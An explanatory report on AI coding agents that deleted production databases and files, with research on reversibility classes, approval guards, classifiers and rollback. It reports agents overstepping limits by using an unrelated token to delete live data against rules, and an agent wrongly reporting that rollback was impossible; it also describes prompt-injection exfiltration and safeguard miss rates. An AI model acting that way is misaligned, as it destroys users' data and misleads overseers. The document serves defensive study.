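PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on Saturday 25 April, before the data was recovered. According to Crane, PocketOS's agent was running in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it found that some login details didn't match. To fix this, it deleted a volume, the virtual disk on which a service keeps its data.

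Nobody had asked for that. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names, and he writes that he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent Railway one `volumeDelete` request for the volume that held the production database, the live one that PocketOS's customers used. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

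Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. If someone had deleted it from Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

The backups also seemed to be gone. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS restored the newest backup he could recover, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment processor was still billing them.

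### The agent's explanation

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. It added that it had broken a rule against running destructive commands without being asked. Crane called the reply a confession, and several news reports quoted it.

The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model writes such an answer from the text in front of it, which by then included the commands, the rules and the user's question. It has no separate record of how it chose an earlier step, so it could write an equally convincing apology citing a reason that had played no part. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to treat the details with skepticism because the chatbot had supplied some of them. The evidence for the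 deletion request is much stronger, because Crane published the request and Railway confirmed carrying it out.

The agent also called deleting a database volume the most irreversible action possible. That was a fair description of how Railway's API was supposed to work, but this deletion could be undone.

### How the data came back

Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restore took 30 minutes from when they got in touch. But Crane had publicly alerted Cooper and a colleague on X within ten minutes, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Most of the two days went on reaching someone who could do the restore.

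Crane believed that the backups had been on the deleted volume and were gone, but Railway's account differs. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains that customers can schedule their own backups, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case hardware fails or it loses a data centre. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which kind Railway restored, and Cooper's statement mentions both. The disaster backups seem more likely, but in either case Crane could not have found the copy or restored it himself.

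The two sides also disagree about the token. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, and that the token in this case covered the whole account. He accepted that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be right, because those limits control which workspace or project a token can reach, and Crane wanted to limit the actions it could take there. A token limited to the production project could presumably still have deleted that project's volume.

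Several early reports overstated the loss. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, described the missing three months as a permanent loss. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention a recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) later reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. This account relies on statements from Crane and Railway, who had argued publicly over the incident but agree about the recovery.

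Even a full restore would have lacked the bookings that customers entered over the weekend, while PocketOS was running on the three-month-old copy. Somebody presumably had to merge those bookings into the restored data.

### What Railway changed

Railway gave the API the same 48-hour deletion delay as the dashboard. A reply to sungkhum in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirmed this within days of the incident. Railway also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups, and Abdelwahab promised to look again at the page where customers create tokens.

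With this delay in place, Crane could have undone the deletion himself on Friday afternoon. The delay would help less at a company that closes for the weekend, because a 48-hour window that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon. It also covers only the deletion of the volume. If an agent connects to the database and deletes the tables inside it, the volume still exists, so there is no volume deletion for Railway to undo.

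### Customers who got a different answer

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer made the same request by mistake. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's forum, antjanlaban (2026) explained that a database would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place. The customer deleted one of them through the API, but it was the one that held the production data. The customer asked whether Railway had any copy from before 20:40 that evening.

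A Railway employee, sam-a, replied that the API had deleted the volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. When a customer deletes a volume there, Railway queues the deletion and e-mails the customer a link for restoring the volume. The reply didn't mention disaster backups. The forum shows only an approximate date for it, but it was probably written before the PocketOS incident. About two weeks after the reply, Railway reversed an identical deletion for another customer, whose complaint had by then reached millions of people. The first customer's data may also have been restored, because the thread ends with sam-a's reply and sam-a had answered a duplicate of it elsewhere.

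There is no evidence that the publicity caused the different outcomes. Railway may have had a usable copy in only one of the two cases, or sam-a may not have known about the disaster backups.

The next customer sought the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. In early May, docrocket-mad reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a command inside the database had destroyed all the tables of a children's education business. Within 20 minutes, the customer cited Abdelwahab's post and requested the same check of the disaster backups. The reply was that the cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted part of Railway's infrastructure, whereas here the volume was intact and the database had executed a valid command. Railway could not roll back individual commands for customers who had made no backups of their own.

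The thread was open to the community, and it isn't clear whether the person who answered worked for Railway. Nobody told the customer whether a copy of the disk from the night before existed. Such a copy would contain the tables, whichever command had destroyed them later. The distinction may therefore describe what Railway is willing to restore more than what it could restore. The customer accepted the distinction but remarked that the PocketOS post had arguably given the impression that Railway protects against more than it does.

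Customers could have protected themselves against this kind of loss. According to Railway's *Backups*, a customer can back up a volume by hand or on a daily, weekly or monthly schedule. Railway now advises customers with production data to combine these backups with point-in-time recovery and exports stored elsewhere.

A documented restore can fail too. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2 describes having backups, but each restore created a volume that never connected to the database. A Railway employee promised to bring in the engineers, and four days later mycal2 was still asking for news. Railway eventually recovered the data another way and admitted that the normal restore would never have worked.

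Customers can check the length of a promised recovery window beforehand and can usually use the window without asking anyone. Discretionary help depends on whether a copy exists, who reads the request, and whether they decide that this kind of mistake qualifies. Atlassian's customers had the same experience with deleted Bitbucket repositories. It is always worth asking for such help quickly, but an agent can't count it as a recovery window when deciding whether to delete something.

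### Replit and an RDS database

Since 2025, news outlets have reported other deletions by agents because the losses were large or the circumstances strange. Nobody counts the deletions that agents carry out correctly or that users reverse, so we can't estimate the failure rate from these cases. Most of the recent ones involve Anthropic's models, but that may only reflect how many programmers use them.

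In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted a production database belonging to SaaStr, which runs events for software companies. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions that this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, reported at the time that the agent told him a rollback was impossible, but that he tried Replit's rollback function anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the data by hand.

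Madden also lists a case where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a developer's RDS database on AWS and its snapshots, which held two and a half years of records. The developer, Alexey Grigorev, could not restore the database himself, but he reported that AWS support found a copy he couldn't see and restored it about a day later. This fits AWS's statement that recovery "might be possible" for a few days after a deletion. As with Railway, the recovery was at the provider's discretion.

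### When the agent deletes the wrong thing

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 emptied the production database of a comparison website within about ten minutes. The developer had connected the agent directly to the database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands on its own. According to the Russian security news site SecurityLab, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, older versions of Prisma need a "shadow database", a scratch copy in which they replay past changes. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

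Prisma wipes a shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, because the database is supposed to contain nothing of value. In this case, the reset erased the data in all 22 tables, including nearly 130 entries about software tools and all the users, reviews and likes. Prisma then began rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of files. Two tables were missing afterward because the old files didn't include them. The agent noticed, stopped, and told the developer that it had destroyed the database.

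The developer recovered much of the content from backups and data that survived elsewhere, but had to rebuild part of the site. It was a personal project, and the main source is the developer's own Reddit post. Madden, who works for Prisma, treats the case as genuine and argues that tools, not agents, are to blame for such losses. Prisma was promoting a new version without a shadow database at the time, although Madden partly blames its own earlier product. He also points out that when a warning blocks a program, the error message often names the option that overrides it. In another case he cites, an agent working on a single field dropped 87 tables because a settings file pointed to the production database.

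A developer reportedly lost 48,218 files to a similar confusion in September 2026. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes how he asked Claude Code to repair some software for analysing stock options, working only on copies. It finished ten of eleven jobs without trouble, but the last was to clear out an old test folder that contained 614 junctions. A junction in Windows looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk, and these led to the developer's live files. The cleanup followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300.

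The deletion took 103 seconds, or more than 460 live files a second, so a person watching the screen could hardly have stopped it in time. The project's Git repository lost its stored contents and history. Its index, the list of file names, survived, so Git could still list thousands of files but couldn't restore any of them. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* adds that the logs folder was also affected and that the developer had no proper copy on GitHub.

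Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that Claude Code's rewind function doesn't cover files the agent deletes with shell commands. Reddit users suggested file-recovery software and Windows' shadow copies. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* found no firm information on how much the developer recovered. The developer has since deleted the original post, which makes this one of the hardest cases to check.

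Data can sometimes be recovered without a backup if copies exist elsewhere. In August 2026, Sebastien Guillemot was using Claude to write a script that would clean up temporary files safely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the agent tested whether the script would block the deletion of his home directory, and it did. But the test reused the same variable for its own cleanup, which then deleted the directory. Guillemot had no daily backup, but he recovered most of his data from Git, a package manager's files and the logs of earlier agent sessions.

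### A lost television season

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season.

TV4 disputes this. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the broadcaster first cited a technical fault and knew nothing of an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own, and later that day TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff was to blame, not AI. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes a flat denial from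 Lindqvist, while Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* interprets her comments as leaving some room for AI involvement. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

Both versions could describe a person who told an agent to clear the wrong folder or one who deleted the folder without an agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private. The case is therefore poor evidence about agents. The accounts agree that the backup system failed and that the raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, though this would take several hundred days of work.

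### The cases compared

| Case | What disappeared | Promised recovery window | Who could restore it | What came back | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A production volume | None through the API, 48 hours through the dashboard | Railway's staff | Apparently everything | Strong: customer and provider agree on the main facts |
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | A production database | A rollback function, which the agent said would not work | The customer | The data, by the founder's account | Moderate: mostly the founder's posts |
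| Claude Code and RDS, 2026 | A database and its snapshots | None left | AWS's staff | The database, by the developer's account | Moderate: the developer's own account |
| Claude Opus 5 and Supabase, July 2026 | The contents of 22 tables | Not reported | The developer, from backups and other copies | Part of the data | Fair: a Reddit post, which Prisma accepts |
| Claude Code and the junctions, September 2026 | 48,218 files and a Git history | None in Git or Claude Code's rewind | Perhaps the developer, with recovery software | Unknown | Weak: a Reddit post that its writer has deleted |
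| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | A finished television edit | A backup that failed | Nobody, but editors can redo the work | Only the raw footage survived | Disputed: anonymous sources against the broadcaster |

### Two opposite mistakes about recovery

An agent can treat an irreversible action as if it could be undone. The PocketOS agent sent a request that Railway's documentation described as permanent, and the Supabase agent ran a command whose name suggests a harmless comparison. The evidence doesn't show whether either agent considered recovery, but a person who had read the documentation would have known that neither action could be undone.

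In most of these cases, the agent also seems to have been wrong about what it was deleting. An agent that mistakes live data for a scratch database or a folder of test copies will conclude that it doesn't matter whether the data can be recovered, so it needs to check the target first. It takes only seconds to look up which service uses a volume, read the server name in a database address, or list where a folder's junctions lead.

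The other mistake is to declare data lost while somebody can still restore it. Replit's agent reportedly did this, and so did some of the journalists who covered PocketOS. Such a claim can make a temporary loss permanent, because the user may stop looking until the recovery window closes, or keep working on a disk where new files overwrite the deleted ones. An agent that has tried everything its permissions allow knows only that it can't restore the data itself. It should report that, along with the exact name or ID of what it deleted, the time, and who else might hold a copy. Crane had the volume's ID and antjanlaban knew the time to within minutes, details a provider's staff would need.

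The agent should then stop. Abdelwahab says that a person who notices a mistake tends to ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* (Tom's Hardware) describes such a case from August 2026, in which the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an earlier error.

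## Classifying an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Many developers want an agent to take reversible actions on its own and ask a person before irreversible ones, because asking before every action is slow and an agent that never asks may delete a production database. The agent's software then needs a way to tell whether an action is reversible before running it.

### Why a tool's name is not enough

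A tool's name isn't enough to tell whether an agent's action is reversible, because the same tool can be used for both reversible and irreversible actions. On Amazon S3, for example, whether anyone can undo a deletion depends on whether the request's arguments include a version ID and whether the bucket has versioning on.

Tools that seem only to read data need checking too. A database command that starts with `SELECT` normally just reads, but it can call a function that changes data, so Waghmare and Sufi don't accept the first word as proof that a command is harmless. An AI model that helped review their labels rated the browser tool `browser_find` as having no effect because it missed an option that saves the results to a file.

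Whether an action can be undone also depends on who takes it and what happens next. An administrator of one GitHub repository may be able to delete it but not restore it. An edit to a private file is easy to undo until a colleague changes the same line.

### Five classes, from R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, assuming that each call succeeds as requested.

| Class | What it means | Example | Suggested policy |
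|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Listing staged changes in Git | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state itself, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
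| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Removing someone's access to a project | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can take back the effect or compensate for it | Sending a private document to a stranger | Never act without a person's authorization |

R3 also covers all changes to access, passwords and the availability of a service, even if the agent could reverse them itself. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this puts two different ideas in one class.

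Each tool starts with the class that fits its broadest effect, and rules can then lower the class for particular arguments. A tool that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. A company can also lower a class for its own systems if it records a reason, but it can't lower the class of a disclosure. For example, it can treat edits to a private file as R1 if its software saves a copy and confirms this before each edit. If the copy fails, the original class applies. In the tests, the system withheld the edit every time a copy was unavailable.

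The published software is simpler than the suggested policies. It prompts a person about any action from R2 to R4 and leaves the agent's existing permission settings in force for R0 and R1.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They classed 333 as having no effect and 115 of the other 203 as irreversible. That is more than half of the tools that change something, but the count doesn't show how often agents use them.

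### Hints in the Model Context Protocol

Those servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Since March 2025, it has let servers attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, which a blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains:

- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool changes nothing.
- `destructiveHint` means that the tool may delete or overwrite things and not only add them.
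- `idempotentHint` means that repeating a call with the same arguments is safe.
- `openWorldHint` means that the tool deals with outside things, such as websites.

If a server leaves the hints out, the agent's software should assume that the tool changes things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with outside systems.

None of the hints indicates whether anyone can undo the action. Deleting a file from a bucket with versioning is reversible even though it's destructive, and publishing a package is often permanent even though it only adds something.

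Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes to compare them with their own labels. Read-only tools became R0, and any other tools that reach external systems became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others became R1. No combination of hints produces R2, because no hint covers compensation.

Of the 481 tools that could be compared, the two methods agreed on 363 and differed on 118. The hints gave the higher class for 85 of these and the lower class for 33. For 20 tools, an agent relying on the hints would have acted without the approval that the labels required. Ten of the tools labelled irreversible had hints that described them as read-only. For another 41 tools, the agent would have asked for approval that the labels didn't require. Where the hints and labels disagree, either could be wrong.

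Hints can also be false, since a malicious server can describe a tool as read-only and use it to delete files. The Model Context Protocol's developer page *Class ToolAnnotations* therefore warns against basing any decision about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. But most programs trust any server the user has installed, according to the Model Context Protocol blog post. The post recommends using hints to decide when to show a warning, and relying on sandboxes or network controls when safety would otherwise depend on a hint being true.

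Hints also describe each tool separately, but the danger may come from combining tools. A tool that searches e-mail is fairly safe alone. If the same agent can also read web pages and send messages, an attacker can plant instructions on a page that make the agent find private e-mails and send them out.

### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that accounts for an agent's earlier actions. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

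They applied the guard to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads, and τ²-bench simulates customers who need help with flights, shop orders or phone service.

The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949 runs that contained one, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of these successes to a particular action. The guard would have requested approval before all 29 actions. With a simpler rule that requires approval for any action that writes data, the agent would have needed approval for 18 of them.

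The other 11 cases all depend on how the guard treats web visits. Visiting a page can send information out as well as read it, for example when an agent opens a web address that contains a password. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard also caught only 18. The result supports watching web visits more closely, but doesn't show that the five classes are better at stopping attacks in general.

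The guard didn't reduce the number of approval requests either. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule, or about 1.6 times per run for both. Only 119 of the 770 originally successful runs would have finished without a request. A rule that required approval only for high-severity actions would have cut the total to 1,087 but caught only nine of the 29 attack actions. Saving copies of private files removed only one request from the runs without an attack, because few of the recorded actions were edits that a copy could reverse.

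Nobody answered these requests, since the runs had already happened. A hurried user might have approved the attacker's action.

### Testing the promised undo

An R1 label is accurate only if the undo method behind it works, so Waghmare and Sufi tried several methods on small test projects. The failures included a soft reset that lost the markers of an unfinished merge, a whole-file restore that erased another writer's work, and a table drop that left an empty internal table behind in SQLite.

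Other failures happened when somebody else had made changes after the agent acted. In one test, an agent made a Git commit and a colleague then added another. The usual undo command moves the branch back by one commit, so it removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. In a SQLite test, an agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Dropping the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but destroyed the row. Checking for later changes before undoing prevented the loss in both tests, but left the agent's mistake in place until someone dealt with it.

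The browser tests show why a single label may not fit every use of a tool. When a form saved every change locally, its text survived closing the tab in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. Neither of the two recovery methods tested restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor in any of these browsers. The registry labels closing a tab R3, which is too strict for the self-saving form and may be too lenient for the editor.

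### How far to trust the labels

The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Only Sufi has completed a human review, rating 148 of the 150 tools he examined. For 139 of these, he approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI model. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six.

The disagreement was greatest over R1. Sufi agreed with this label for only one of the 31 tools that had it in the registry. He rated the other 30 higher, which is worrying because the suggested policy lets an agent use R1 tools without asking.

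Some of the disagreement comes from unclear definitions. If changing a shared calendar automatically notifies an outside guest, one reviewer may count the notification as a disclosure while another looks only at whether the agent can restore the calendar. The software gave the expected class in all 738 automated checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules the software uses, so the checks couldn't reveal a bad rule.

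Waghmare and Sufi also didn't measure whether the system reduces harm in real use. For now, the classes are more useful for deciding what to ask about an action than for getting reliable answers.

### POLAR's search for a way back

Another approach is to look for a way to undo each action just before the agent takes it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that refuses a call unless it can find a sequence of further calls that would reverse or offset the effect.

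POLAR uses rules written by a person who knows the tools and a record of the current state, which it rebuilds from the actual database at each turn. The rules specify which tools undo which others, under what conditions and at what cost. For example, rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number, so it counts as compensation rather than an exact undo.

POLAR gives each step in the sequence a score between 0 and 1. For an exact undo, the score is the rule writer's confidence in the rule. For compensation, POLAR multiplies that confidence by the share of value that remains. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10%, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. An action that uses up something irreplaceable or sends something outside the system scores zero.

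POLAR gives the whole sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step and blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. The cancellation above would pass, but it would fail if the agent also had to e-mail a certificate. POLAR doesn't carry out the sequence, so it can't confirm that the undo would work.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the three kinds of customer service in τ²-bench. It improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. In airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. But in retail tasks, the score of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

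The retail losses probably came from blocking actions that customers wanted. POLAR often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations because they have effects outside the shop's database. With GPT-OSS-120B, it blocked the tool for returning delivered goods 150 times. A customer who asks for a return usually doesn't need a guarantee that the agent can undo it.

Even the airline gains may not come from the search. Kang and colleagues also tested a version restricted to exact undo rules, which blocked almost every change because the airline rules contain none. One model gained 0.087 points with this version and 0.080 with the full system. Blocking nearly every change therefore worked about as well as searching for ways to undo changes, perhaps because the right response in many of the airline tasks is to change nothing.

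POLAR can also ask the user to confirm instead of refusing. This might suit shops better, but Kang and colleagues have no verified results for it. POLAR detects consent by looking for words such as "okay" in recent messages. The Korean word list has no check for negation, so POLAR could mistake a refusal for consent.

### When the user changes the task

Zhai and colleagues classify actions to work out how much of its work an agent can keep when the user changes the request halfway through. Their four classes are idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible.

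Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. In MCP, the word has its more usual meaning, that repeating an action has no further effect. Deleting a file can be idempotent in the MCP sense, since a second attempt finds nothing to delete. A program that confused the two meanings could treat a deletion as harmless.

Suppose an agent is planning an indoor dinner when the user switches to an outdoor barbecue. Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new plan, such as a proposal already sent out for the dinner. It keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for what it can from that point on, and replans the rest. If the conflicting action is irreversible, no method can fully satisfy the new request.

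In tests with simulated tools, this method scored 3.07 out of 5 for result quality, about the same as the 3.17 for restarting from scratch. It discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for a restart. But it processed more text, about 137,000 tokens (the units in which language models read and write) compared with 117,000, so saving completed work didn't reduce the computing required. The test also favored the method, because each change of plan contradicted a compensable action the agent had already taken.

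Zhai and colleagues also propose measuring a task by the share of its available tools that are harmless or exactly reversible. They infer that if this share is 75%, at least a quarter of an agent's steps should be difficult or impossible to undo. This follows only if the agent uses all its tools equally often, but an agent with four tools might read 50 files with one and send a single e-mail with another.

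### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible. The estimate comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers who build software on Anthropic's models. Anthropic's own model, Claude, rated each call based on its context. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions.

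The figure is rough. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, and they couldn't tell real actions from tests. Claude probably couldn't see whether a storage bucket kept old versions. The sample covers only late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of it was software engineering, where agents make long series of small edits. The percentage also depends on how "irreversible" is defined. Anthropic gives an e-mail to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, but Zhai and colleagues would class that e-mail as compensable.

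At this rate, an agent that makes 250 calls a day would take two irreversible actions a day on average. Asking a person about those two actions is far more practical than asking about all 250, if the agent's software can identify them.

### Approval fatigue and automatic checks

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file edit and terminal command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users could avoid the requests by confining the agent to a sandbox, which takes work to set up, or by turning off all permission checks, which is usually unsafe.

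In August 2026, Anthropic made a third option, auto mode, the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that a classifier checks each tool call and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

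Anthropic compared the classifier with people who approved commands by hand. According to Hyrax, the people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, although Anthropic was testing its own product.

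Hyrax also reports that users approve 97% of requests in normal use. That figure is weaker evidence, because most requests may deserve approval. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. A developer could therefore mark the irreversible steps in the plan and ask users about them there.

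The classifier still let 116 of the dangerous commands through. In a separate test described in BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its task. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary requests. A user who relies on it therefore sees few needless interruptions but still needs backups.

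Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting works well for mistakes that the user can reverse afterwards, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

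### Reversibility is not severity

A mistake can do serious harm even if it can be corrected, as when the misdirected payroll run left staff without rent money. Some irreversible actions are trivial, such as an agent sending a customer a thank-you note.

Reading data can also be dangerous, even though it changes nothing. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of agents' actions from 1 to 10, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, among the highest of any group of actions. A system that classified actions only by what they change would label this R0 and allow it.

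Waghmare and Sufi therefore intend their classes to work alongside separate checks on harm and permission. For example, a clinic could let its agent send routine appointment reminders without approval, even though nobody can unsend them. It could still require approval before the agent changes a prescription, even if the change is easy to undo.

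## Checkpoints and rollback for agents

Approval requests and automatic checks stop many harmful actions but not all, so many agent programs also save checkpoints, records of an earlier state that the user or the agent can return to. Returning to one is called rollback, or rewinding. The damage a rollback can repair depends on what the checkpoint contains.

### What a rollback leaves in place

An agent's work can change three things:

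- its conversation and memory, meaning the instructions, tool results and notes that the model reads before each step
- the files and running programs on the machine where it works
- outside services, such as a bank, a mail system or a cloud database.

Suppose a café owner asks an agent to reorder 4 sacks of coffee. The agent enters 40 in a spreadsheet and e-mails the supplier an order for 40. The owner notices and rewinds the agent to a checkpoint from before the task. This removes the order from the conversation and restores the spreadsheet. But the supplier still has the e-mail asking for 40 sacks, because the agent's software has no access to the supplier's mailbox.

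The rewind also removed the agent's record of the order. If the owner repeats the request, the agent may order 4 more sacks without correcting the first order, and the supplier could deliver 44. Before rewinding, the owner should note what the agent has sent to anyone else.

### Checkpoints in coding tools

Claude Code creates a checkpoint at each prompt that starts a new turn. According to Anthropic, it saves a copy of a file before changing it with one of its editing tools. Users can rewind the conversation, the files or both. Rewinding the files restores those that the editing tools changed and deletes those they created. jaan-to's *Checkpointing* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's guide from January, adds that checkpoints remain available when the user resumes a session, and that Claude Code deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes the setting.

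The biggest gap is still in tracking changes made by shell commands, which Anthropic warns about. The exception is a file that an editing tool also changed in the main conversation. Edits by subagents, the helpers to which an agent hands parts of a task, can also go untracked. CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same gap with shell commands in CodeBuddy Code, a rival tool.

A file checkpoint can't undo a command that empties a table on a remote database server, because the command doesn't edit a local file. Replit's rollback seems to cover more than files, since SaaStr's founder reported that it restored his production database. Users can't assume that "rollback" covers the same things in different tools.

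Rewinding can also undo too much. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a survey of 12 agent frameworks, which lists a complaint from a user of the code editor Cursor that restoring a checkpoint also reverted the work of unrelated agents. Someone who runs several agents in Cursor could give each one its own Git worktree and have it commit often, so that Git can recover each agent's work separately.

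If the user restores only the files, the conversation still describes edits that no longer exist, and the agent may build on them. The user should tell the agent about the rewind or restore the files and the conversation together.

### AgentRewind

Coding tools usually leave the decision to rewind to the user. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that lets the agent decide. It works in five steps:

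1. Each time the model is about to choose an action, AgentRewind records the conversation and the state of the agent's working folder together.
2. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it asks to rewind. AgentRewind gives it a list of checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each one.
3. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about the failed attempt, such as which guesses turned out to be wrong and what to try next.
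4. AgentRewind restores changed and deleted files, removes new ones and cuts the conversation back to the same moment. It copies the earlier tool results from its log, so it doesn't run those tools again.
5. It adds the note to the restored conversation, and the agent continues from there.

AgentRewind doesn't restore running programs or undo network requests and calls to outside services.

To test it, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, a program checks it against the list and describes only the first requirement it fails. The run fails if the agent fails the same requirement five times in a row.

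In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a Git repository's history and also recover colleagues' work from deleted branches. That work survives only as unreachable objects, so cleaning the history before putting the work back on a branch permanently destroys it. An agent that does things in the right order can solve every task without rewinding.

With the model GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the share of completed tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. It also did better than restarting each failed task from scratch with notes, and better than having a second model block unsafe actions. Zhuang and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time:

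| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note on the failed attempt | 51.2% |

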